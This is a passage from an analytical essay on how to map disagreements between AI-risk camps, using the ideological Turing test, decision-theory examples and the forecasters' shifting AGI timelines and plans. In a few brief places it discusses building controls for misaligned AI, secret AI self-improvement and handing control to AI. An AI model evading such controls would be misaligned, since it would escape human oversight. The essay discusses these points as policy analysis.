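| Catastrophe, nearly total ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| Possible concerned participant | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |
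| Possible sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |

The people in the second and third rows both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The person in the second row thinks there is nothing left to learn, while the person in the third has almost no evidence either way and could change their estimate to almost anything. Research is worth much more to the person in the third row, so the two might reasonably prefer different plans.

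In the last two rows, Lohn shows that the two camps in the forecasting study could hold equal Belief in catastrophe while giving probabilities 250 times apart. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. But this result depends on the formula. If both camps split their ignorance evenly, their estimates differ only by a factor of two. Lohn presents the example as a mathematical possibility, and thinks the camps' arguments point to different levels of Belief.

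He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers would be hard to combine. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to safety, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

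### Disputes that survive a definition

Chalmers would clarify the terms first. He suggests asking what role people want a concept to play, and then what can play that role. An AI that does most paid work matters for employment policy, and one that automates AI research matters for the timing of a halt. These may be different systems, so a plan can name the relevant ability instead of "AGI".

But the choice of word sometimes has consequences of its own, as Chalmers accepts for laws and contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a trigger tied to AGI, so the two companies couldn't settle a dispute about the word by giving each meaning its own subscript. The trigger was gone by the time OpenAI released Astra. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A treaty on superintelligence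 would have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues avoid part of it by stating their limit in floating-point operations, but they still have to justify the number.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can genuinely disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Each may be tacitly arguing for how the word should be used, which Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. The dispute over calling AI "normal technology" fits this description. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title but wouldn't have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as exceptional. A researcher at MIRI could accept their definition of "normal" and still object to governments thinking about superintelligence the way they think about electricity.

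Marques replies in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people can argue over the best use of "AGI" with no policy at stake, and they can disagree about a halt while using every word the same way. The argument about "normal" matters because of whether governments should restrict AI development before serious harm appears, a question that doesn't need the word. Chalmers's test can uncover that question, but the answer depends partly on what governments ought to do, and "ought" is one of his bedrock terms.

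Calling a dispute merely verbal is therefore risky. As Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, when a dispute is correctly diagnosed as verbal, the right response is to declare it over. Someone mapping cruxes who dismissed the dispute about "normal technology" as terminology would leave out a disagreement about when governments should act.

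## Would each camp accept the map's account of it?

By showing their account to the people it describes, mapmakers can check whether they have dismissed a real disagreement as terminology or attributed to a camp a belief it doesn't hold. The most demanding version of this check is the ideological Turing test, in which someone tries to state an opposing view so well that its holders think one of them wrote it.

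### How the test works

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had claimed in an interview that liberal economists could explain what their opponents think, but that their opponents couldn't do the same. Caplan replied that anyone could measure this. He offered to enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among five real ones.

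To test a crux map this way, the mapmaker would write a short first-person statement of one camp's reasons, and several members of the camp would write their own at the same length. Other members would then read all the statements without names and judge which ones camp members wrote. The map passes if they attribute the mapmaker's statement to a camp member about as often as they do the genuine ones.

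The statement has to include what would change the camp's mind, since a crux map is supposed to identify that. People at MIRI would probably accept "I support a halt because alignment is hard" as something a colleague wrote. They might object to "if alignment turned out to be easy, I would drop the halt", because Scher and colleagues also give other reasons for a halt.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) shows why the judges mustn't know who wrote each text. Its author, a libertarian, tried to argue as a liberal, and more readers judged the attempt a failure than a success. The author's first explanation was that readers knew they were reading a libertarian and were on their guard. The second was that the text lacked aggressive rhetoric, so a text can also fail because of its tone.

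Small camps make the test harder to run. Suppose 20 judges each read a genuine statement and 70% accept it, while another 20 each read the map's statement and 65% accept it. With so few judges, even a gap of almost 30 points could be chance. Members of a small research group may also recognise one another's prose.

In a larger experiment that scored the answers differently, *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 1,200 people, 200 from each side of three potentially divisive issues in the UK, and asked them for reasons for and against their own position. An argument passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. Mutual understanding was high on all three issues. This is encouraging, but people can agree with an argument that has nothing to do with why they hold their view.

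Judges can also prefer an imitation to the real thing. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, judges identified GPT-4.5, when it played a persona, as human more often than they did real people. The paper's explanation is that judges compare what they read with their own idea of a human. Similarly, a well-read outsider could write a more typical case for a halt than a real supporter with unusual reasons.

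### Signing, correcting and not objecting

The maps of AI risk described so far rely on weaker checks, if they have any. One is to have both camps sign the text, as Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project did with their statement of common ground. But people also sign compromises, so a signer may find the text acceptable even if they wouldn't have given the same reasons unprompted.

Another check is to let the camp correct a draft. Rosenberg and colleagues shared results with their participants, who suggested changes to the researchers' account of where the camps agreed and disagreed. This is a good way to catch false statements but a less good way to catch omissions, because people correcting a draft tend to work within its outline, and the mapmaker still decides which corrections to accept.

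The weakest check is that nobody objects, because people who disagree may also stay silent. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Scott Alexander's critique of their essay point by point because they expected the two sides to keep talking past each other. According to thezvi, Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, criticised Plan A after committing not to engage further.

### What the camps wrote for each other

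The forecasting study came closer to a real test. In a survey at the end, participants named the three best arguments for each side, so the researchers could compare each camp's own case with its opponents' version. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that each camp could summarise the other's arguments mostly as the other camp would have.

Much of it matches. Both camps' lists of arguments for low risk include the many things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of real-world evidence for theoretical arguments. A sceptic with the alias Blake, writing as a member of the concerned camp, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

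But the first argument on the concerned camp's list, that survival requires many things to go right, is missing from the sceptics' summary. This omission could be serious, because the missing argument reverses the sceptics' own leading argument, or it could mean little, since the researchers quote only one concerned participant making the point. The concerned camp's summary also has no heading for the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, although timing was one of the largest differences between the camps.

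The sceptics also named precaution as one of the best arguments for concern, much more than the concerned camp did. By precaution they meant that people should be very careful about even unlikely scenarios if they are extremely dangerous. But someone who puts the risk at 20% has little need for an argument about unlikely events. The sceptics may have given the reason they would find persuasive themselves, and any mapmaker could easily make the same mistake.

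The researchers judged the summaries themselves, knowing which camp had written each one, and didn't ask participants whether the other camp had understood them. When asked for their opinion of the other group in general, seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied or worse. Some participants added that the other side was misunderstanding their arguments. The researchers acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument. Their evidence rules out gross ignorance of the other side's case, but it doesn't show that each camp would accept the other's account of its views.

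### Krier and the authors of Plan A

In July 2026, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answered Krier's criticism. It begins with a list of alleged false representations, and three of the items show how different such complaints can be.

| What Krier wrote | What the authors replied |
|---|---|
| The authors call the lack of a "central planner with authority to regulate AI worldwide" a fundamental issue with the status quo | They mention it as a constraint on the plan, and don't propose to create such a planner |
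| The plan reflects a view that "all profits accrue maximally to the labs" | Not all profits will go to the labs, though AI companies will be the biggest winners |
| The plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little space for trial and error | "Plan A is extremely iterative", because it buys ten more years for experiments |

The first item is a claim about what the authors think, and they reject it. They know best what they think, and a reader can also check the quotation in context. The second exaggerates something they do believe. One commenter found the complaint close to nitpicking, since the authors expect most of the remaining profits to go to Nvidia and a few other firms.

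In the third item, Krier was predicting what the plan would do, so it isn't a misrepresentation in the same sense. Someone can understand exactly what the authors intend and still expect a large change at the outset to leave less room for experiment. Several commenters objected to the list on similar grounds. Two days after publication, the authors edited *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* to make it less combative and removed two of the most ambiguous items, which they still consider misleading.

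The ideological Turing test applies only to the beliefs a map attributes to a camp, so a mapmaker has to keep those beliefs separate from criticism of them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by another critic of the plan, similarly separates reasons to think the plan would fail by its authors' own standards from reasons based on what the critic personally cares about. One of the plan's authors thanked the critic on LessWrong for a "thoughtful critique".

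Krier's views were also hard to describe. In the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a co-author says that the central disagreement is whether superintelligence is real, and that almost everything else follows from it. The co-author guesses that Krier thinks AI will never fully automate the supply chains for robots and chips, but admits to not understanding his views very well. Krier had already written that asking whether he believes in superintelligence misses the point. He doubts that great capability must take the form of a single entity with drives of its own. He would therefore have rejected a map that gave disbelief in superintelligence as his crux.

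Zvi Mowshowitz was more careful about labelling. He put ten common objections to Plan A into his own words and marked the list "not intended to pass ITTs" (ideological Turing tests). One entry says that the market can handle alignment and that "it is all easy, stop worrying". Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes in full, is more specific. He expects companies to keep improving alignment and control as capabilities grow, because both are useful properties for a product to have. A supporter of that view could easily tell which version was written by someone who holds it. Mowshowitz's list fairly represents the objections he met, but not the reasons behind them.

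### One worldview seen from another

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation for why such accounts go wrong. They describe a worldview as a bundle of mutually reinforcing assumptions, vocabulary, methods, predictions, ways of interpreting evidence and possibly values. Someone who reads a sentence from one worldview with the assumptions of another will find it foolish.

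Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no evolutionary pressure on the African savannah to push human forecasting to its limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that biology sets the limits of human ability, and they count people's tools, including AI, as part of that ability. They read his reply several times and still couldn't work out exactly where they disagreed with him.

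In that reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project nevertheless gets much of Narayanan and Kapoor's view right. It says they believe superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and they later described their own view in nearly the same terms. It suggests that they expect 50 to 100 years before anything more transformative, but makes clear that this is a guess. It also recognizes that recursive self-improvement, its own key point of disagreement, is "something of a sideshow" for them. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander's cruxes are quite different from theirs, so an account can state a camp's beliefs accurately and still be wrong about which ones matter to the disagreement.

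This explanation could become an excuse, since any author can tell a critic that they have misread the work from outside. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat the barrier as absolute. They report good results from eight to ten moderated conversations in a year. Talking live made it easier to understand the other side, and participants felt freer to ask stupid questions because they could edit the conversations before publication.

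### What passing leaves open

If a map fails a blind test, and its tone didn't give it away, it is wrong about what the camp would say. Sometimes the person described rejects the account outright. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the philosopher William MacAskill as optimistic that the people who build superintelligence will use their power wisely. Someone who appears to be MacAskill replied "Definitely disagree!" and explained that he expects people to ruin the future even if alignment goes well.

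Passing is weaker evidence, because people may not know why they hold a view. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on this question in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their judgements with shared theories about what would plausibly cause them. Outsiders who know the same theories give much the same explanations.

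This is a problem for the test, because a mapmaker and a camp could agree on the camp's reasons by drawing on the same plausible story. Someone who has spent a year writing out an argument probably knows more about their reasons than a shopper does, but the forecasting study gives some reason to doubt this. For both camps, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds, yet neither camp listed its peers' opinions among its best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a change of mind among trusted peers would signal new information, but they can't rule out simple deference.

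People in these debates also doubt one another's stated reasons. The Plan A author who called superintelligence the central disagreement thinks that critics often cite real-world bottlenecks when they actually expect less capable AI. thezvi goes further and suspects that some people reject superintelligence *because* they want to keep worrying about governments, though he exempts Krier. The critics would presumably reject such an account whether or not it was true, so asking them wouldn't settle the matter.

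A camp's acceptance of the map's account of why it holds its views is evidence for that account only if the camp is more likely to accept it when it is true. If members would accept a flattering account of their reasons 80% of the time whether or not those reasons moved them, their acceptance is no evidence. The same goes for rejecting an unflattering account. A company's staff would probably reject the claim that their leaders want to build superintelligence first for the status, even if it were correct.

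Authors also choose their published reasons partly for their readers. Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A, objected to its framing of a race with China. Mowshowitz says he has always hated that framing too, but defends keeping it because most readers would otherwise dismiss the scenario as unrealistic. He cites Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, as saying that people in Washington now think and talk this way. A map built from the scenario's text might therefore list the race as one of the authors' reasons, even though it is partly a concession to their audience.

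## Can an author's beliefs be read off a plan?

Readers who distrust an author's stated reasons can work backwards from the plan, asking what someone would have to believe to recommend it. Usually several answers fit, because different sets of beliefs and values can lead to the same recommendation. This problem is called underdetermination. It can arise even when people have opposite expectations about AI, as when two such teams published a joint list of policies in 2025.

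### The workshop that found no disagreement

In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, along with Kapoor and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a statement based on this and other conversations. Larsen, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan then rewrote it until it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November.

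Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. But all five thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that AI wouldn't be discovering new science independently by early 2029, which has already proved wrong.

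Even the shared forecasts meant different things to the two teams. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, so a perfect score on a programming test wouldn't show that AI can replace programmers. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work, but treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

The two teams also agreed on six policies. For three of them, a reader can identify each team's separate reasons from the joint statement and the essays that AI Futures Project and AI as Normal Technology published on their own.

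| Shared recommendation | Reason of the *AI 2027* authors | Reason of Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fund alignment research, but also build controls that work on a misaligned AI | Controls buy time while AI is close to human level, but will fail as it becomes superhuman | Controls can work without alignment, and don't seem especially hard to build |
| Don't give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | Nobody can yet show that an AI is safe enough, though a handover may make sense once somebody can | Controlling AI and deciding how to use it will remain work for people |
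| Watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very fast | This would probably lead to a rapid jump in capabilities | Outside bottlenecks would probably prevent such a jump, but secrecy would hinder oversight anyway |

The other three are more transparency and independent auditing, more technical expertise in government, and the spread of AI through the economy. The authors give joint reasons for these. For example, they think wider use of AI will bring immediate benefits, teach people about its weaknesses and help defenders against AI-enabled attacks.

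The rule about critical systems shows that a shared policy can mislead readers about the beliefs behind it. The team that wrote *AI 2027* is the more worried one, yet it can imagine dropping the rule, when a reader might expect it to keep the rule longer. Several members of that team also worked on *AI 2040*, which describes a world that begins handing control to AI in 2040.

The agreement also depends on which policies the authors chose to discuss. AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and expects conflict when a measure against one risk makes another worse. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor would then tend to worry less about extinction. Most of the six shared policies don't involve that kind of trade-off.

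### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of settlement an incompletely theorised agreement. People accept a particular decision or rule without agreeing on the deeper principle that justifies it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example, because its drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such agreements on AI policy between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about its distant ones. They recommend the approach when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and some practical problem can't wait. One of their examples is a law against opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. Some people would support it because of what companies and governments already do with such systems, and others because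 one group might someday use them to lock in its own values indefinitely.

Stix and Maas also describe ways this can go wrong. Since nobody has worked through the reasons behind the agreement, nobody knows when it will break down. Agreement on the rule about critical systems might end once a developer can show that its AI is aligned. Agreeing too early on one policy can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. And people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", that leads to no policy. The 2025 statement is more specific, since it calls for independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, but it doesn't say what should happen when an auditor finds a system unsafe.

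Narayanan and Kapoor think common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs, because even the easy measures will be hard to achieve. That is probably the right priority for someone trying to pass a law, but it makes crux mapping harder, because the text of such an agreement leaves out the beliefs that the map is supposed to contain.

### How little one recommendation reveals

The invented choice between halting and proceeding shows how much room there is for different beliefs. If a halt is certain to hold, it is worth attempting when the chance that alignment is hard, *p*, is greater than *c*/0.40, where *c* is the penalty for delay and enforcement. Three people might fill in the numbers like this:

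| Person | Chance that alignment is hard | Penalty for a halt (*c*) | Chance needed to justify a halt | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 0.12 | 30% | Halt |
| Ben | 15% | 0.04 | 10% | Halt |
| Carla | 50% | 0.24 | 60% | Proceed |

Ana and Ben recommend the same plan, although Ana's probability that alignment is hard is more than three times Ben's. Ana and Carla agree about alignment but recommend opposite plans. Grouping the three by plan therefore would not group them by their beliefs about alignment.

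A recommendation to halt implies only that *p* is more than 2.5 times *c*. This sets no minimum for *p*, because *c* could be zero or negative. Someone who wants a halt mainly to give governments time to deal with mass unemployment might see the delay as a benefit, and would then support the halt even if alignment were certain to be easy. The real plans are compatible with an even wider range of beliefs, because their authors can also disagree about whether a halt would hold and how much it would help.

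An author may also not have compared expected values at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject using probabilities of AI catastrophe to set policy. As AI Futures Project quotes them, such probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who holds that principle might oppose a halt even while thinking catastrophe fairly likely, so Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to strict limits on AI doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is.

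### Why more choices may not help

Readers might hope to infer an author's beliefs by seeing enough of their choices. A theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 seems to support this. In his model, an act leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among all such acts meet certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected value, with a single set of probabilities for the states.

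The probabilities are unique only if an outcome has the same value in every state, which is often unrealistic. In health insurance, the states are sickness and health, and a person may value the same sum of money more in one than in the other. Buying generous cover therefore doesn't by itself show whether someone thinks illness is likely or expects to need money badly if they fall ill.

The general argument takes one line. Let *P* be the person's probabilities, *a(s)* the outcome of act *a* in state *s*, and *U(s, a(s))* the value of that outcome in that state. Let *Q* be any other set of probabilities that gives each possible state some chance. Then

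$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a(s))=\sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,U(s,a(s))\right]$$

The term in brackets is a new set of values. Someone with probabilities *Q* and these new values ranks every act as the first person does, so nobody could tell the two apart by their choices.

Suppose, for example, that a fourth person, Dev, thinks there is only a 20% chance that alignment is hard. Each loss matters 2.5 times as much to him as to Ana if alignment is hard, and 0.625 times as much if it is easy.

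| | Ana (50% hard) | Dev (20% hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from proceeding if alignment is hard | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Loss from halting if alignment is hard | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Loss from proceeding if alignment is easy | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Loss from halting if alignment is easy | 0.17 | 0.106 |
| **Expected loss from proceeding** | **0.325** | **0.325** |
| **Expected loss from halting** | **0.245** | **0.245** |

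Dev might have a reason for some of this. If alignment is hard, "catastrophe" may mean that everyone dies, whereas if alignment is easy, it may mean that criminals misuse AI and most people survive. It's harder to see why a delay should also matter four times as much in the first case as in the second. A reader could reasonably consider Dev's values peculiar and conclude that Ana's beliefs are the more likely ones. But that conclusion depends on an assumption about what people value, which can't be inferred from the choices alone.

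One response is to describe the outcomes in more detail, so that "extinction caused by misaligned AI" and "a disaster caused by criminals" count as different outcomes, each with a fixed value. This makes the values more natural, but Savage's proof requires preferences over acts that pair outcomes with states in every possible way, including an act that leads to extinction by misaligned AI in a world where aligning AI is easy. It isn't clear what it would mean to prefer such an act to another.

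Researchers who want to recover probabilities in these cases mostly add information beyond the person's choices, such as what the person says. Readers of a transition plan have to do the same. Savage assumed a ranking of every conceivable act, but these readers usually know only the author's favourite among a handful of options.

### Hope, forecast and compromise

An author's statements about a plan can also be ambiguous, because plans mix what the author wants with what the author expects. AI Futures Project introduced *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but one plausible enough to aim for. Hamamoto explains that carrying out Plan A is the recommendation, while its effects are predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally.

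Richard Ngo calls the scenario an "optimistic forecast". He worked on it as a part-time consultant, and the AI Futures Project paid him to write down the unresolved criticisms. He complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism.

Ngo's main example is the handover to AI in 2040. The authors may think this is the best future available, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one that readers will find easiest to support. Each possibility implies different beliefs. Ngo wants a much slower handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and the handover starts a year later. He thinks most people couldn't understand such a change that quickly, let alone consent to it. The authors may agree but consider anything slower politically impossible, and readers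 can't tell from the scenario format.

Ngo raises a similar objection to the pace of progress after the deal, which the authors describe as "five centuries in five years". He doubts that anyone wants this, even people who want faster AI development. He advised the authors to remove all dates after the deal, since the right pace would depend on how research goes and what citizens vote for. He also worries that by settling for what seems achievable, the authors make better outcomes look unrealistic.

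The complaint is fair of the main text alone, but the authors resolve some of the ambiguity elsewhere. A commenter on Ngo's critique pointed to the appendices, which discuss how plausible and desirable various policies are, and to a section on the handover. Hamamoto found an especially clear note about the story's economics. In 2032, the American government pays each adult citizen $45,000 from fees on chips and robots, while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. The authors call the smaller payment "a concession to political reality" and say they don't consider it fair. Without that note, a reader might have taken the payment to reflect their view of what Americans owe to foreigners.

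Even a plan's dates can mislead, since the timeline in *AI 2040* is not a forecast that all six authors share. In the scenario, AI research would become fully automated in 2030 if nobody intervened. When the team began the project, Larsen thought there was a roughly even chance of this happening by that year. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo expects things to go somewhat faster.

Readers also infer more from the plan than it states. Axios wrote that the authors believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, although the authors take an indefinite halt seriously as an alternative to Plan A.

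Someone can work on a plan without preferring it. In the comments on the announcement of *AI 2040*, a person who had spent many months helping to produce it praised it as the most detailed plan available but said it wasn't the best they had seen. They would rather go straight to a long halt, or restrict the chip supply enough to slow progress by 15 to 30 years.

### What authors can add

Authors can help most directly by stating a probability. If Ben recommends a halt and says there is a 15% chance that alignment is hard, his penalty for a halt must be below 0.06. If Ana says 50%, hers could be anything up to 0.20. Once they have stated the belief, their choice reveals something about their values. Greenblatt does this by giving a risk of AI takeover for each of his plans. A separate estimate of how likely the plan is to happen helps readers tell whether an author expects it or only hopes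 for it. *AI 2040*, for example, gives Plan A low odds, so its authors clearly don't expect it to happen.

A conditional recommendation shows when a person would switch plans. If Ana says she would stop supporting a halt once the chance of hard alignment fell below 30%, a reader who accepts the other numbers in the example can work out that her penalty is 0.12 without knowing what she currently believes about alignment.

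*AI 2040* provides a rougher version, which hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*. It recommends the indefinite halt, Plan S, insofar as a deal between the United States and China would be stable and building more capable AI early on either wouldn't make safety research much easier or would add more danger than it was worth. It recommends Plan A if the deal would be unstable and more capable AI would be both helpful and safe. That covers two of the four combinations. Someone who expects a stable deal and thinks more capable AI would help with safety has to weigh one answer against the other, and *AI 2040* doesn't explain how.

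According to hardlyworking1, Larsen thinks one part of the plan, building many new data centres during the slowdown, is a good idea only if three things are true: fast growth in computing power has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the data centres are doing, and the arrangement for destroying them if the deal fails will work. A reader who doubts any of the three therefore knows that Larsen would change this part of the plan if he shared the doubt.

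When two people have the same favourite option, their second choices can still reveal different beliefs. Suppose that sabotaging rival projects would reduce the risk from hard alignment as much as a halt and avoid the penalty *c*, but add 13 percentage points of risk from war. Compared with proceeding, Ana expects to gain 8 points from a halt and 7 from sabotage, so sabotage is her second choice. Ben expects to gain 2 points from a halt and lose 7 from sabotage, so his second choice is to proceed. Their second choices differ because they hold different beliefs about alignment, which could not be seen from their first choices.

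The real rankings are informative in the same way. Hamamoto reports that Plan A's authors are sympathetic to a halt, call racing "atrocious", and consider even a well-executed campaign of sabotage significantly worse than a halt. Their second choice places them much closer to MIRI than their first choice does. A reader who saw only Plan A might expect them to dislike halting and racing about equally, because the plan looks like a compromise between the two.

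However, rankings can't solve the deeper problem. Dev would rank the three invented options exactly as Ana does. A reader who assumed that catastrophe is equally bad in every state would conclude from his ranking that he puts the chance of hard alignment above 32.5%. He actually puts it at 20%, but the reader would have to ask him to find that out.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably decline to give a number, but they say what would count against their view. They accept that the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within a decade. They also write in AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

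## Do plans change when beliefs change?

When Narayanan and Kapoor name events that would count against their view, they are predicting how they would react to things that haven't happened yet. Several people who wrote plans have changed their forecasts considerably since 2025, so we can check whether their recommendations changed too. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, found a mistake in a prediction he had been making about other people.

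### Arnold's 15% argument

Arnold thinks there is at least a 60% chance that alignment is too hard to solve without a pause of six years or more. He can imagine a lower figure, but anything under about 15% seems crazy to him, and he argues that rushing ahead would be horribly irresponsible even at 15%. By that reasoning, anyone who half agrees with him about alignment should support a global halt of ten years or more.

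In *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement*, he takes this back. He had imagined moving one "belief slider" from 60% to 15% without changing any of his other beliefs. Someone who sincerely believed 15% would probably disagree with him about many other things too.

The halt-or-proceed example, with *c* at 0.04, shows why this matters. A 15% chance that alignment is hard passes the 10% threshold for a halt that is certain to hold, but not the 40% threshold for one with a 25% chance of holding. Turning the formula round gives the confidence in the halt that each person needs:

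$$q>\frac{c}{0.40\,p}$$

At 60%, *q* has to be above 17%, and at 15% it has to be above 67%. If the second person also thinks delay is more harmful, and puts *c* above 0.06, no treaty is reliable enough.

The first of two rejoinders Arnold reports is that a person who puts only a 15% chance on alignment being hard may worry mainly about other dangers, and may prefer to work on the remaining 85% of cases. If other work could cut the risk in those cases from 5% to 2%, it would lower this person's estimate of overall risk by about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2 points for a halt that is certain to hold. For someone who puts the chance of hard alignment at 60%, the same work would lower the risk by 1.2 points and the halt would lower it by 20.

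The other rejoinder is that Arnold's argument makes most sense for someone who wants to get the risk below an acceptable level, such as 5%. Others might prefer a plan that is more likely to work but only cuts the risk from, say, 70% to 35%. If that plan has a 50% chance of working, it reduces the risk by 17.5 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for a halt that would cut the risk from 70% to 5% but has only a 20% chance of working.

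Arnold doesn't consider either rejoinder decisive, but he had no strong answer to them. He has withdrawn an argument he used to persuade other people, but his own plan is still a long pause. He also admits that the argument was partly political, since he wanted a larger coalition.

Arnold took a while to absorb the correction. He had agreed in an earlier discussion that Greenblatt's counterarguments made sense, but he later went through the same argument with someone else. Agreeing with a point in conversation is therefore weak evidence that a person's beliefs have changed.

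A commenter on the retraction came close to making the same mistake in the other direction. They hoped to persuade people that a pause is unlikely and that alignment isn't known to be impossibly hard, expecting them to then want to work on aligning today's kind of AI. Arnold replied that if nothing short of a long pause would work, people might as well try for one. The commenter granted that this third belief, that only a long pause would work, would matter to anyone confident of it.

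### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Few people have published their changes of mind as thoroughly as the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median dates for AGI from forecasts going back to 2018. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, then moved to 2028, and reached the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

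In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates only slightly earlier than April's.

The sharp change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, all of these forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research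 that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

The table sets the team's forecasts beside its recommendations. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| When | Forecast | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, after *AI 2027* | AGI in 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2031 (Lifland) | Transparency, published safety arguments, coordination with China, and slowing down if safety requires it |
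| Late 2025 | AGI in 2030 (Kokotajlo) or 2035 (Lifland) | Two near-term policies, with a fuller plan to follow |
| July 2026 | AI research fully automated by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Plan A, a verified slowdown until 2040 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than before | Regulate American companies first, then seek the international deal |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (all authors) | Pause or greatly slow the whole industry now, then seek the international deal |

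If the recommendations had depended on the dates, the team should have asked for less as the dates moved later. Marsh did ask for less in the late-2025 entry, the guest post *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, with which most of the staff tentatively agreed. But Marsh kept the list short because many proposals look good until someone traces their effects through a scenario, not because AGI seemed further away.

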